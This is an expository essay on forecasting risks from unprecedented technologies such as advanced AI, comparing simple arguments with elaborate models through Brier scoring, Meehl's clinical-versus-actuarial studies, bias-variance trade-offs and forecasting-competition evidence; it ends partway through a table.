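# Simple Arguments and Elaborate Models in Forecasting Unprecedented Technological Risks

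## What is being compared, and how forecasts are scored

A forecast of technological risk estimates how likely a technology is to cause a particular harm by a particular date. Nuclear engineers have made such forecasts for reactors since the 1970s, and insurers make similar ones for floods. Forecasts about artificial intelligence are newer, and regulators have begun to ask for them. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate the models' risks by "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) notes that there is no consensus on what those methods are. Some forecasters use a short argument and others use a computer model, and their estimates can differ widely.

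Suppose a reader has a simple argument and an elaborate model that disagree about the chance of a catastrophe this century. The argument is that companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at nearly everything, and nobody yet knows how to make sure that such systems will do what people want. Its author concludes that the chance is at least one in ten. The model has a hundred parameters and gives a chance of one in two hundred. (These figures are invented, and the disagreement could as easily run the other way, with a simple argument for low risk, such as that people have always expected doom from new machines, and a model that gives a high risk.) The reader has to decide how much to believe each of them before the outcome is known.

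*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides this kind of modelling into building scenarios and putting numbers on them. The modeller picks a scenario, such as a criminal group using an AI system to break into a power company. Experts then estimate how often such groups try, how likely they are to get through each stage of the attack, how much damage a successful attack does, and how much AI raises each of these numbers. They give ranges because nobody knows the exact values. A computer draws a random value from every range, calculates the damage, and repeats the process thousands of times. This procedure, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible outcomes instead of a single figure. The model is causal, meaning that it represents what produces what, so a user can change one part, such as the company's defences, and see the consequences.

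### Four meanings of "simple"

Writers on forecasting use "simple" to mean at least four different things, so it isn't enough to say that the argument is simple and the model is not.

When statisticians call a model simple, they usually mean it has few parameters, the numbers that somebody must set before the model gives an answer. A straight trend line has two, a starting level and a slope. Any two parameters may also rise and fall together, and Jackson and colleagues point out that five parameters make ten such pairs and ten make forty-five. The formula is n(n − 1)/2, so the reader's hundred-parameter model has 4,950 pairs.

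Psychologists who study judgment call a prediction mechanical if a fixed rule combines the evidence, so that two people with the same inputs get the same answer. They call it clinical if an expert weighs the evidence in their head. A fixed rule may have thousands of parameters, and many real forecasts mix the two methods. For example, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses a formula to forecast when AI will take over the work of programming and then of AI research. Its makers describe some of the inputs as "intuitive guesses", and they adjust the output by judgment before they state their own views.

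Philosophers measure an argument's simplicity by counting its premises. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith sets out the case for worry as a chain of claims and gives a probability for each. A shorter chain is simpler in this sense, however difficult its claims are. *Simple versus complex forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2015) uses a fourth definition, under which a forecasting process is simple if its users can understand it, however many variables it has.

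A method can be simple in one of these senses and elaborate in another. Averaging fifty expert opinions is easy to follow and has no parameters to estimate. Yet each opinion may rest on a long chain of reasoning that nobody has written down, so the forecast may depend on a very large number of premises. A regression with two variables, which gives each variable the weight that best fits past data, has only three parameters and one main premise, that the past relation will hold, but many of the people who rely on it could not explain it. A model can also be elaborate without containing any probabilities. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) lays out a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of events that could cause it. It marks events only as happening or not happening, on the grounds that many of the quantities are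 too uncertain to estimate.

The useful contrast here is between a simple argument, which is a forecast that rests on one or a few premises or quantities, and an elaborate model, which is a forecast computed from many linked assumptions, parameters or steps. Base rates and trend lines are both simple arguments. The other senses of "simple" still matter, because evidence for "simple" methods often concerns only one of them. For example, a study in which a fixed rule beats an expert does not show that a rule with three inputs beats a rule with thirty.

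### Reference classes, baselines and tests

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team that was writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. As he recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he asked everyone to write down privately how long the book would take, and the answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, whose own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's, how similar teams had fared from the same point. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. Kahneman's team took another eight years to finish the book.

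The other teams formed a reference class, a set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one. The 40 percent was a base rate, the share of cases in the class that had a given outcome. Forecasting from such cases is called taking the outside view. The team had taken the inside view, reasoning from the particulars of their own project, such as the chapters already written and how long those had taken. (The phrase "outside view" has since come to include trend lines, expert surveys and the feeling that an idea sounds weird, which is why Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Taboo “Outside View”*, wants people to drop it.) Kahneman calls the accuracy of the outside forecast in this one case a fluke, and rests the argument on general grounds rather than on the story.

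A forecaster can combine the two views. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) propose starting from the average of the reference class and adjusting towards the forecaster's impression of the case, with the size of the adjustment depending on how well such impressions have predicted past outcomes. If a publisher's enthusiasm for manuscripts has been unrelated to their sales, the best forecast of sales for every new novel is the average for its class.

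The forecaster still has to choose a reference class. For a novel, it could be other books by the same author, books on the same topic, or all hardcover novels, and each would give a different figure. Kahneman and Tversky describe a trade-off in which a narrower class contains books more like this one but fewer of them. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a class the reference class problem. An event can be described in many ways, and its probability can change with the description. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that versions of the problem arise for rival definitions of probability as well as for the one that treats it as a frequency.

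A base rate can also serve as a baseline forecast, which is a forecast made by a trivial rule and used as a standard for judging more elaborate ones. The other common baselines are "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue." Baselines take almost no effort to produce, so a model isn't worth the effort of building unless it forecasts better than they do.

A model's success on old data does not show that it can forecast well, because anyone who searches through enough variables will find some that happen to match past outcomes. Green and Armstrong describe a 1970 demonstration in which Armstrong obtained a close statistical fit from random numbers. The remedy is to test the model out of sample, on cases its builders did not use to construct it. The cleanest such test is a forecast recorded before the event.

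### The Brier score

The Brier score is the usual way to score a probability forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave an event a 10% chance scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 if it happens and (0 − 0.1)² = 0.01 if it does not. The score for a set of questions is the average, and lower is better. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

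Squaring has a useful consequence: a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what they actually believe. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

and the last term vanishes only when f equals p. For events that really do happen a tenth of the time, a constant forecast of 10% averages 0.09. Rounding down to "never" costs a little, at 0.10, and inflating the figure to 30% costs more, at 0.13. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The other term, p(1 − p), is the part of the score that comes from the unpredictability of the events themselves, which is why raw scores on easy and hard questions are not comparable.

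The meteorologist Glenn Brier devised the score for weather forecasts. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through ten forecasts of rain, which came to 0.19. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, so someone with no skill at telling one occasion from another could have done no better than to say 30% each time, for a score of 0.42. The forecaster had cut the baseline's error by more than half. (Brier added the squared gap for "no rain" to the one for "rain", so his figures are double those on the scale above.)

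A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. The forecaster who said 10% and scored 0.81 may have been exactly right, since one in ten such events should happen. Distinguishing skill from luck requires many forecasts, and more of them for rarer events. If independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, it takes about 300 of them to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The Brier score also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% probability and another gives it 0.01%. If it does not happen, both score almost zero. If it happens, they score 0.980 and 0.9998, a difference of about 0.02 for a hundredfold disagreement. Under the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what occurred, they would score 4.6 and 9.2 if the disaster happened. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in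 *False Dichotomy Alert*, suggest rules of this kind where the stakes lie in rare extremes. Even a better scoring rule needs outcomes, however. In a forecasting tournament, people compete by giving probabilities on the same questions. Taleb and Tetlock wrote in 2013, in a passage quoted in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), that nobody had worked out how to run one for probabilities below 1%.

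### What "unprecedented" takes away

A risk is unprecedented when the harm has never happened and nothing similar has happened often enough to serve as a substitute. Human extinction through AI is the clearest example. For such risks, forecasters have no set of past cases from which to calculate a frequency or fit a model. In 1977, Kahneman and Tversky called such problems "essentially unique" and gave as examples the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 and the date of a cure for leukemia. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), estimates of existential risk from AI rely on theoretical argument and expert judgment about situations that have never arisen.

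It also lacks feedback. An insurer can check a flood model against flood records and repair it. Builders of AI risk models have no such record for catastrophes, and Jackson and colleagues note that the outcomes that would validate a model are the ones it is supposed to help people avoid. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose a partial substitute called reciprocal scoring. Organisers divide forecasters with strong records into separate teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. The teams learn their scores within days, even on a question about the next twenty-five years. But the scores measure how well they anticipate other good forecasters, who may all be wrong together, so Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock treat reciprocal scoring as an imperfect proxy for accuracy.

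Forecasters also have no agreed reference class for advanced AI. One classes it with new technologies, another with new weapons, and a third with the arrival of a more intelligent species. Each class's history supports a different forecast, and there have been no AI catastrophes or near-catastrophes to show which comparison is right.

The lack of a reference class is usually a matter of degree. Cyberattacks have a long history, even if AI-run attacks on a whole country do not. Forecasters can also sometimes find a usable class by changing the question. Kahneman and Tversky observed that development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost but easier to compare by percentage over budget.

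Most of the evidence on simple and elaborate forecasts comes from events that repeat, such as diagnoses, sales, elections and storms. The tournaments that made superforecasters famous, people with a record of top accuracy on short-range questions, also used events of this kind. Tetlock and colleagues explain that the organisers chose questions that would resolve soon, about events that experts considered between 10% and 90% likely. They added in 2022 that nobody had tested whether the same selection and training would help with rare, extreme events. A reader comparing a two-sentence argument with a hundred-parameter model therefore needs to know how far lessons from repeated events apply to an event that has never happened.

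The answer may differ from lesson to lesson. The rule for multiplying probabilities holds for any event, but a model's weights might have to be estimated from data on a thousand patients. It therefore makes sense to consider a forecaster's choices one at a time, roughly in the order they arise. Either an expert or a rule has to combine the evidence, and the data limit how detailed a rule can be. The resulting forecast then has to be compared with two simple ones, that nothing will change and that the trend will continue in a straight line. For an event with no history, the forecaster must still choose a starting number, then decide whether to break the event into steps, and then decide how far to trust a detailed story about how it would happen.

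## Deciding whether a rule or an expert should combine the evidence

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess wanted to know whether the Illinois parole board could predict which prisoners would break the terms of an early release. He took the records of 3,000 men who had left three prisons on parole and chose 21 factors, such as age, type of offence, work history and previous convictions. Each factor scored 1 if it was in the man's favour and 0 otherwise, and Burgess added up the points without trying to work out which factors mattered most.

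Even so, the totals separated the men well at the extremes. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives figures for 1,000 of them. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 with fewer than five.

Prison psychiatrists had also classified the men as likely to violate parole, unlikely to violate it, or doubtful. Burgess published the comparison in 1928, and later accounts disagree about how accurate his rule was. The table shows how often each kind of prediction came true. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces the passage from the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book that contains his figures.

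| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting violation |
|---|---|---|
| One psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Another psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's rule, in Meehl's account | 76% | 69% |
| Burgess's rule, in Recht's account | 86% | 51% |

On Meehl's figures, the rule was a little worse than the psychiatrists at identifying the men who would succeed and much better at identifying those who would fail. On Recht's figures, which treat ten or more favourable factors as a prediction of success, it matched or beat both psychiatrists at both tasks. The samples may explain the difference. Meehl gave the number of cases as 1,000, which Grove and Meehl (1996) corrected to 3,000 in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Recht's counts at the extremes work out at 1.5% and 76%, the rates that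 Burgess (1936) reports for Joliet prison alone in *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*. Either way, the comparison gave the psychiatrists an advantage, because they could leave a hard case as doubtful while the rule had to classify everyone.

Illinois began using the method in 1933. Prison staff looked up a man's group in an "experience table", which showed what share of similar men had violated parole. Some of the inputs were judgments. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026) describes one called "social type", with categories such as hobo and ne'er-do-well, and traces such ideas to the eugenic criminology of the period. Burgess had fixed how to combine the evidence, but people still decided what counted as evidence, and their prejudices influenced those decisions.

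### Meehl's question

Meehl turned comparisons of this kind into a general question. If an expert and a rule receive the same fixed set of data about each case, and there are only a few possible outcomes, which predicts more accurately on average?

Meehl considered only questions with something like a multiple-choice answer, and he thought that clinicians were indispensable for open-ended ones. The data could include interviews and impressions if somebody had recorded them in a form a machine could process. He was mainly interested in actuarial rules, which are mechanical rules whose numbers come from past frequencies. An income threshold for a tax credit is a mechanical rule but not an actuarial one.

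By 1954 Meehl had found between 16 and 20 relevant studies, and in all but one the rule did about as well as the clinicians or better. A typical study concerned 162 new students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk predicted their grades by putting their school rank and an aptitude score into an equation. Counsellors had both numbers, several more tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. For the men, the counsellors' predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with actual grades, and the clerk's had 0.45. For the women, the correlations were 0.69 for the counsellors and 0.70 for the clerk. Meehl counted this as a draw. He was cautious about the studies as a whole, because nearly all of them predicted either success in training, reoffending, or recovery from a psychosis.

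The best-known later tally is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, led by William Grove. It covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour that compared human judgment with mechanical prediction for the same people. Grove and his colleagues excluded studies where the expert and the rule each had information that the other lacked. In most of the remaining studies, the clinician had all the rule's information and more, and in none did the rule have more than the clinician. A method counted as the winner only if it led by at least about the difference between 50% and 60% correct. Grove and Meehl report 64 wins for the rule, 64 near-ties and 8 wins for the clinician. The full version, from 2000, gives almost the same results, at 46%, 48% and 6%. The researchers looked for a common feature in the clinicians' eight wins that might identify a field where experts do better,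 but found none. The clinicians' training or experience also made little difference.

Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2006 but included only statistical rules. Recht reports that, across 48 predictions, the rule did better in 52%, the clinician did better in 10%, and the two were about equal in 38%.

Algorithms seldom do worse than experts in this literature, but close to half of the comparisons were near-ties, so the frequent summary that "algorithms beat experts" is too strong. A near-tie is still a reason to use the algorithm where it is cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula.

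Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined the reviews that favour structured assessment of offenders, and found that two thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier and that 89% had serious flaws. A new review followed, with its plan registered in advance. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) pooled 31 studies that directly compared tools with unaided judgment, covering 45,673 judgments of risk. The tools predicted reoffending better, even after an allowance for the studies' weaknesses. So the finding has held up under more careful testing, at least for crime. The case for rules is weaker in medical diagnosis, where they have rarely beaten doctors in the few direct comparisons.

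### Why the best rule cannot lose

Recht argues that Meehl's result is true almost by definition once everybody accepts the terms of the question. The derivation is short.

Take N people. For person i, let xᵢ be the recorded data, yᵢ the outcome (1 or 0, as before) and pᵢ the prediction. A scoring rule S(p, y), where lower is better, gives the penalty for predicting p when the outcome is y. The forecaster's average score is

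S_avg = (1/N) Σᵢ S(pᵢ, yᵢ)

Two people with identical data must receive the same prediction, because the forecaster has nothing else to go on. A scorer can therefore sort everyone into groups with the same data x. If a group has nₓ members, the event happened to a share qₓ of them, and the forecaster predicted pₓ for all of them, then the same average is

S_avg = Σₓ (nₓ/N) [qₓ S(pₓ, 1) + (1 − qₓ) S(pₓ, 0)]

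Each group's prediction appears only in that group's bracket, so the total is lowest when each bracket is as small as possible. Apart from the prediction, a bracket depends only on the scoring rule and the rate at which the event happened in the group. Under the Brier score, the bracket equals qₓ(1 − qₓ) + (pₓ − qₓ)², by the identity given earlier. This is smallest when pₓ = qₓ, so the best prediction for every member of a group is the group's rate.

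In this invented example, we know whether each of 200 parolees has a previous record and whether he had steady work.

| Group | Men | Violated | Rate | Brier score if forecast = rate | Expert's forecast | Expert's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record, steady work | 80 | 8 | 10% | 0.090 | 5% | 0.0925 |
| No record, irregular work | 40 | 12 | 30% | 0.210 | 40% | 0.220 |
| Record, steady work | 40 | 16 | 40% | 0.240 | 30% | 0.250 |
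| Record, irregular work | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0.210 | 90% | 0.250 |
| All | 200 | 64 | 32% | 0.168 | | 0.181 |

The expert in the table is good. A forecaster who ignored the data and said 32% for everyone would score 0.218. But the expert cannot get below 0.168 with these two pieces of data, and any departure from a group's rate makes the score worse. Inconsistency also makes it worse. If the expert's forecasts for the last group average 70% but vary between 60% and 80% from man to man, for reasons unrelated to what the men later do, the score for that group rises from 0.21 to 0.22.

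The derivation is limited because the rates in the table are known only after the outcomes. In practice, a rule's rates must come from earlier cases, so it does well only to the extent that new cases resemble old ones. With many factors, most groups also have too few members to estimate a rate. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no factors allow more than two million combinations, and he had 3,000 men, which is one reason to add up points instead of estimating a rate for every combination. But adding up points puts men with different data in the same group, so a real rule may do much worse than the best one. An expert who happened to guess every group's rate would equal the best rule. The algebra proves that nobody can beat the ideal rule using the same data, but the evidence that crude, real rules usually keep up with real experts comes from the studies.

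### Broken legs

The obvious objection to using a rule is that experts notice things that are not in the data. Meehl himself gave the standard example. A sociologist's equation gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. Anyone who then learned that the professor had just broken a leg and was in a hip cast would lower that estimate.

Meehl granted this, but replied that exceptions can be scored like any other prediction, by counting how often clinicians are right when they say "this one is different". Grove and Meehl add an argument from arithmetic. Suppose an expert and a rule each make a yes-or-no prediction in 1,000 cases and agree in 900. In the other 100, exactly one of them is right each time. If the expert is right in 60 of these, the expert makes 20 more correct predictions than the rule. In the studies, clinicians generally do not make more correct predictions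 than the rule, so their departures from it can't have been right more often than wrong.

They saw a gap in this argument. Some disagreements are deliberate exceptions, while others arise only because the clinician weighs the usual facts inconsistently. The deliberate exceptions might be sound, but counting all the disagreements together could hide this. In 1996 they knew of no study that addressed this possibility.

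Risk tools with an official override provide something close to a test of whether experts can improve on a rule, because assessors override them deliberately. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use* (2025) gathers 21 studies of eight tools for assessing offenders. It measures accuracy by the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender gets a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Among people whose ratings the assessors changed, accuracy fell from 0.674 before the change to 0.593 after it, a loss of almost half of the tool's advantage over chance. In Ontario, according to *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, assessors used the override in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of these overrides raised the risk level. That could make overrides look worse than they are, if closer supervision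 then prevented some of the offences the assessors feared, but it's hard to know how much of the loss this explains.

Bail judges in one American city did no better as a group. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random ones. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Some people evidently can recognize when an algorithm should be overridden, but a judge's own confidence is a poor guide to whether they have this skill. Identifying these people requires a scored record, which is also how forecasting tournaments identified superforecasters.

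Grove and Meehl give two reasons why the hip cast is a safe exception. Anyone can see the cast, and everyone agrees that it prevents a person from walking to the cinema. A parole board that sets aside a score because a prisoner seems remorseful may be wrong about both the remorse and its effect on reoffending. Grove and Meehl advise clinicians to make exceptions occasionally, with a high threshold.

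### How much of this applies to AI risk

An AI catastrophe can meet Meehl's requirement of few possible outcomes, since it either happens by a given date or doesn't, but the other conditions fail. In the notation above, nₓ is zero, so there is no past rate to use, and forecasters haven't agreed on what x should contain. The process isn't stable either, since AI systems change much faster than, for example, medical patients. Recht points out that even rules built on plentiful data become less accurate as the population changes, and that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades after they have stopped working well.

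Recht also says that if new cases have outcomes completely different from past experience, neither the clinician nor the actuary can predict them. Somebody who rejects base rates for AI because nothing like it has ever happened therefore can't rely on experience either, since that experience is of other things. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill made the same point in 1952 about doctors who objected to statistics because every patient is unique. If that were so, he wrote, past patients could not guide treatment by any method. An AI expert can still argue from a theory of how the systems work, but that is a different kind of evidence, and we can learn little about its reliability from the studies of clinicians.

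Defenders of actuarial methods argue that probabilities matter even for unique events. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner who must play Russian roulette once and can choose between a revolver with one live round in six chambers and a revolver with five. There is no long run to average over, but anyone who wants to live would choose the revolver with one round. This seems right, and it refutes the idea that probabilities are meaningless for one-off events. But the prisoner knows how many rounds are in each gun, so the example gives a reason to want a probability for an AI catastrophe without helping us estimate it.

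Consistency is worth having even without past cases. An expert who puts the risk at 5% on Monday and at 15% on Friday, based on the same evidence, has made a mistake at least once. A written rule prevents this and lets critics see which assumption they disagree with, which is difficult when the expert's reasoning isn't written down.

Some evidence also suggests that experts are better at judging individual pieces of evidence than at combining them. In one study that Meehl reviewed, skilled readers of case files rated particular features of people's first interviews. A crude index made from those ratings correlated 0.52 with the people's later progress in a new sample of 47, but the readers' direct predictions from the same interviews were worthless. Another example is a 1941 scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. Its author set the weights by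 judgment, guided by earlier studies, and many of the 30 inputs were psychiatrists' impressions. The scale was right for about 90% of the patients who went into remission and about 85% of those who did not improve, compared with 52% and 49% for the psychiatric staff.

These results give some support to AI risk models in which experts estimate separate quantities and a computer combines them, but I would not rely heavily on these results.

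Researchers had checked the interview index and the electroshock scale against what happened to real patients, but nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe this way. Such a model is mechanical because it combines evidence by a fixed rule, but it isn't actuarial because the rule hasn't been tested against outcomes. Its answers may therefore be consistent but wrong.

Forecasters can also track the results of their own overrides, such as the AI Futures Project's adjustments to the output of its formula. If they record the formula's figure, their own figure and the reason for the difference, they will gradually learn from the nearer milestones whether their adjustments help. The high threshold for overriding makes sense here too. An earthquake that had just destroyed the main factories would justify overriding a trend line for AI chip production, but a feeling that progress is about to stall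 would not.

The studies cannot settle the choice between a simple argument and an elaborate model, because they count both the clerk's two-input equation in Minnesota and Burgess's 21-factor tally as rules. The rules in Grove's collection ranged from a single cut-off score to pattern-recognition software. Those that fitted a weight to each variable did better than plain sums, although the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that equal weights often do nearly as well. When Grove and Meehl set aside one very large study, formulas that let one variable change the effect of another gained only about two percentage points.

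In the disagreement that opened this discussion, the hundred-parameter model is the mechanical forecast and the short argument is the clinical one, since its author weighed a few premises and settled on one in ten without a formula. Meehl's result is not enough reason to side with the model, because his studies compared rules with experts on cases whose outcomes could be checked, and the model has never been tested on such cases.

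## Deciding how much detail the data can support

Once forecasters have settled on a rule, they must decide how many facts it should use. The clerk in Minnesota who looked at two numbers was surely ignoring other things that affect a student's grades, and a rule with more facts could include some of them. But every fact needs a weight, and the weights usually have to come from past cases.

In 2007 four researchers tried to predict what share of television viewers would watch particular sporting events. They had records of 34 earlier programmes, with three facts about each that might explain its audience. Green and Armstrong report that an equation that used one of these facts had 37% less error on 12 new events than two equations that used more. The other facts may well have affected the audience, but 34 programmes were too few to show by how much.

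### Bias, variance and noise

Suppose the researchers had repeated the exercise many times, each time with a different set of 34 programmes. Each set would have given somewhat different weights, and so a different forecast for next year's cup final. Statisticians call the spread of these forecasts variance. The average forecast may also differ from the audience that such a match should be expected to draw, because the equation is too crude to fit the truth, and this difference is called bias. The actual audience will in turn differ from the expected one for reasons that nothing in the records could reveal, such as a power cut, and this difference is called noise.

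The three add up neatly. Let y be the actual audience, f the expected audience, f̂ the forecast from one set of programmes, and m the average forecast over all possible sets. The error of one forecast is then

y − f̂ = (y − f) + (f − m) + (m − f̂)

Squaring this gives three squares and some cross terms. The cross terms average to zero, because y − f and m − f̂ each average zero and the noise in a new event has nothing to do with the old data. So

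expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

A more detailed model usually has less bias, because it can fit the true pattern more closely, but more variance, because it also fits chance variation in its data. In the table, which uses invented figures, the simple model has a bias of 3 and the detailed model 1. The table omits noise because it adds the same amount to every row.

| | Bias² | Variance | Error |
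|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Detailed model | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Simple model, ten times the data | 9 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| Detailed model, ten times the data | 1 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

Ten times the data cuts the variance to a tenth but leaves the bias unchanged, so the less accurate model becomes the more accurate one. With these figures, slightly less than twice the data is enough to make the two models equally accurate. Which model is better depends on the amount of data, so someone who has only seen them compared on a small data set knows little about how they would compare on a large one.

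In ordinary regression, if a model fits p weights to n cases and the noise has variance σ², the variance of its predictions averages about σ²p/n. Each extra weight therefore adds about σ²/n, and a fact is worth including only if it reduces the squared bias by more than that. This means a forecaster can be right to leave out a fact they believe matters. If audience shares typically land 10 points away from their expected value, σ² is 100, and each weight adds about 2.9 to the variance with 34 programmes but only 0.03 with 3,400.

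The count should include weights that the modeller tried and then dropped. One of the losing television equations used only two facts, but a computer had picked them from the three by searching for the best fit, and that search added another chance to fit noise in the data.

### Weights that nobody has to estimate

The simplest way to avoid the variance is not to estimate weights at all. In 1979 Robyn Dawes collected results for what he called improper linear models, which add up the same facts as a regression but don't fit the weights to past outcomes. In one data set, the task was to predict the first-year grades of 90 psychology graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten facts about each, such as test scores and peer ratings. On new cases, the fitted regression's predictions had a correlation of 0.57 with the grades. Equal weights, with all the facts put on the same scale,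 did slightly better, at 0.60. Even random weights with the right signs averaged 0.51, compared with 0.33 for human judges.

This works because facts that predict the same outcome tend to be correlated. A student with high test scores probably has good college grades too, so very different sets of weights rank students in much the same order. The forecaster needs to know which facts matter and in which direction, but can be quite wrong about how much each one matters.

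Equal weighting doesn't always work. In another of Dawes's examples, which used personality test scores to distinguish neurotic from psychotic patients, regression reached 0.46 and equal weights only 0.34. That study had 861 patients, so there was far more data for estimating the weights.

Equal weights also let a forecaster include more facts than a regression could handle. Green and Armstrong report that Andreas Graefe took nine established models for forecasting US presidential elections and gave the variables in each one equal weights, which reduced their errors by 5% on average. He then put all 27 variables from the nine models into a single equally weighted index. Its error was 48% lower than the typical model's and 29% lower than the best model's. Nobody can estimate 27 separate weights from the 17 presidential elections held between 1948 and 2012. A forecast can therefore include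 many considerations, as long as the forecaster doesn't claim to know from scanty data how much each one counts.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues instead studied rules that ignore some of the available facts. Their best-known rule, called take-the-best, chooses between two options, such as which of two cities has more people. It checks the facts one at a time, beginning with the most reliable, and bases its choice on the first one that differs between the two. If only one city has a top-division football team, it picks that city. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with regression on 20 data sets. On the cases used to fit the rules, regression was correct 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, take-the-best was correct 71% of the time and regression 68%, although take-the-best used an average of only 2.4 facts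 per decision, compared with 7.7 for regression.

Three percentage points isn't much, and most of the data sets were small, which is where a rule like this should do well. A method can also be too simple. The television researchers also tried forecasting from similar past programmes, and averaging the five most similar ones worked better than averaging three or using only the most similar one. This makes sense if each programme's result is partly due to chance. A forecast from a single programme is about as simple as a forecast can be, but it has high variance because it depends entirely on one case.

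### How far to trust the tally of 97 comparisons

Green and Armstrong make the broadest claim for simplicity. They gathered 97 comparisons of simple and complex forecasting methods from 32 papers. In 81 of the comparisons, the simple method was more accurate or about as accurate. In the 25 papers that gave figures, complexity raised the error by an average of 27%.

| Kind of method | Comparisons | Simple better or similar | Extra error from complexity |
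|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 4 | 4 | 28% |
| Extrapolation of past values | 62 | 51 | 28% |
| Causal models | 23 | 19 | 25% |
| Combinations of forecasts | 8 | 7 | 24% |
| All | 97 | 81 | 27% |

They conclude that forecasters have not yet shown any need for complexity, but their tally is too weak to be a strong reason to distrust a model with a hundred parameters.

Green and Armstrong's conclusion depends heavily on their definition of simple as understandable to users. They asked other researchers for evidence against it and got few usable studies, typically because the suggested studies had defined complexity by the number of variables in a model. Their tally therefore leaves out much of the evidence on whether adding variables improves forecasts, which is the question a user of AI risk models would most like to answer.

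They also classed averaging and decomposition (breaking a problem into parts and forecasting each one) as simple. Henry Brighton and Gigerenzer, writing in the same journal issue, disagreed about averaging and cited work that treats decomposition as an added complication. The oddest case is Rule-Based Forecasting, which Armstrong helped to develop. According to *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015), it uses 99 rules to choose and weight forecasts, depending on up to 28 features of the data. Green and Armstrong counted it as simple when they tallied one of the large forecasting competitions. Each rule may be easy to follow, but a model with this many parts would ordinarily be called elaborate, and it forecasts well.

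Green and Armstrong did the classifying themselves. They published their ratings so that others could check them, and call their assessments "crude". Researchers who wrote one of the neural network papers objected to how the tally treated their results.

Their comparison also has a problem. For a competition held in 1982, they report that the two simplest suitable methods had 34% less error than the more complex ones. This compares two methods with the average of a mixed group, including some that did very badly, whereas a forecaster would pick one complex method and try to pick a good one. The competition's organisers had compared the best methods with each other and found no significant overall difference between the simple one and the rest.

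The tally still shows that researchers had proposed a great many complicated methods by 2015 and that few had proved useful. An experiment that Green and Armstrong describe helps to explain why people kept using them. Kimmo Eriksson had 200 people with postgraduate degrees read the abstracts of two research papers, after adding a sentence with an irrelevant equation to one of them. On the whole, the readers judged the abstract with the equation to be of higher quality. Formulas in a paper about AI risk may likewise make it seem better than it is.

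### How the elaborate methods caught up

The 1982 competition was the first in a series that Spyros Makridakis has run for four decades. These competitions offer better evidence than the tally. The organisers hold back the most recent values of many time series, such as a firm's monthly sales. Entrants forecast those values from the earlier ones, and the organisers score everyone on the same data.

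In 1979 Makridakis and Michèle Hibon tested forecasting methods on 111 series and found that simple ones did at least as well as the Box–Jenkins method, then the most sophisticated statistical approach. Academic statisticians objected, as Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020) recall in *The M4 competition*. One complaint was that a single person had run all the methods. So in the next study, described in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982), experts ran their own methods on up to 1,001 series. The expert running Box–Jenkins needed more than an hour per series.

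The simple method to beat was exponential smoothing, which forecasts the next value as an average of past values, with less weight on older ones. One parameter sets how fast the weights shrink. The table shows how its rivals did from then on. (A smaller competition published in 1993, known as M2, again favoured simple methods.)

| Competition | Series | Most accurate method | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
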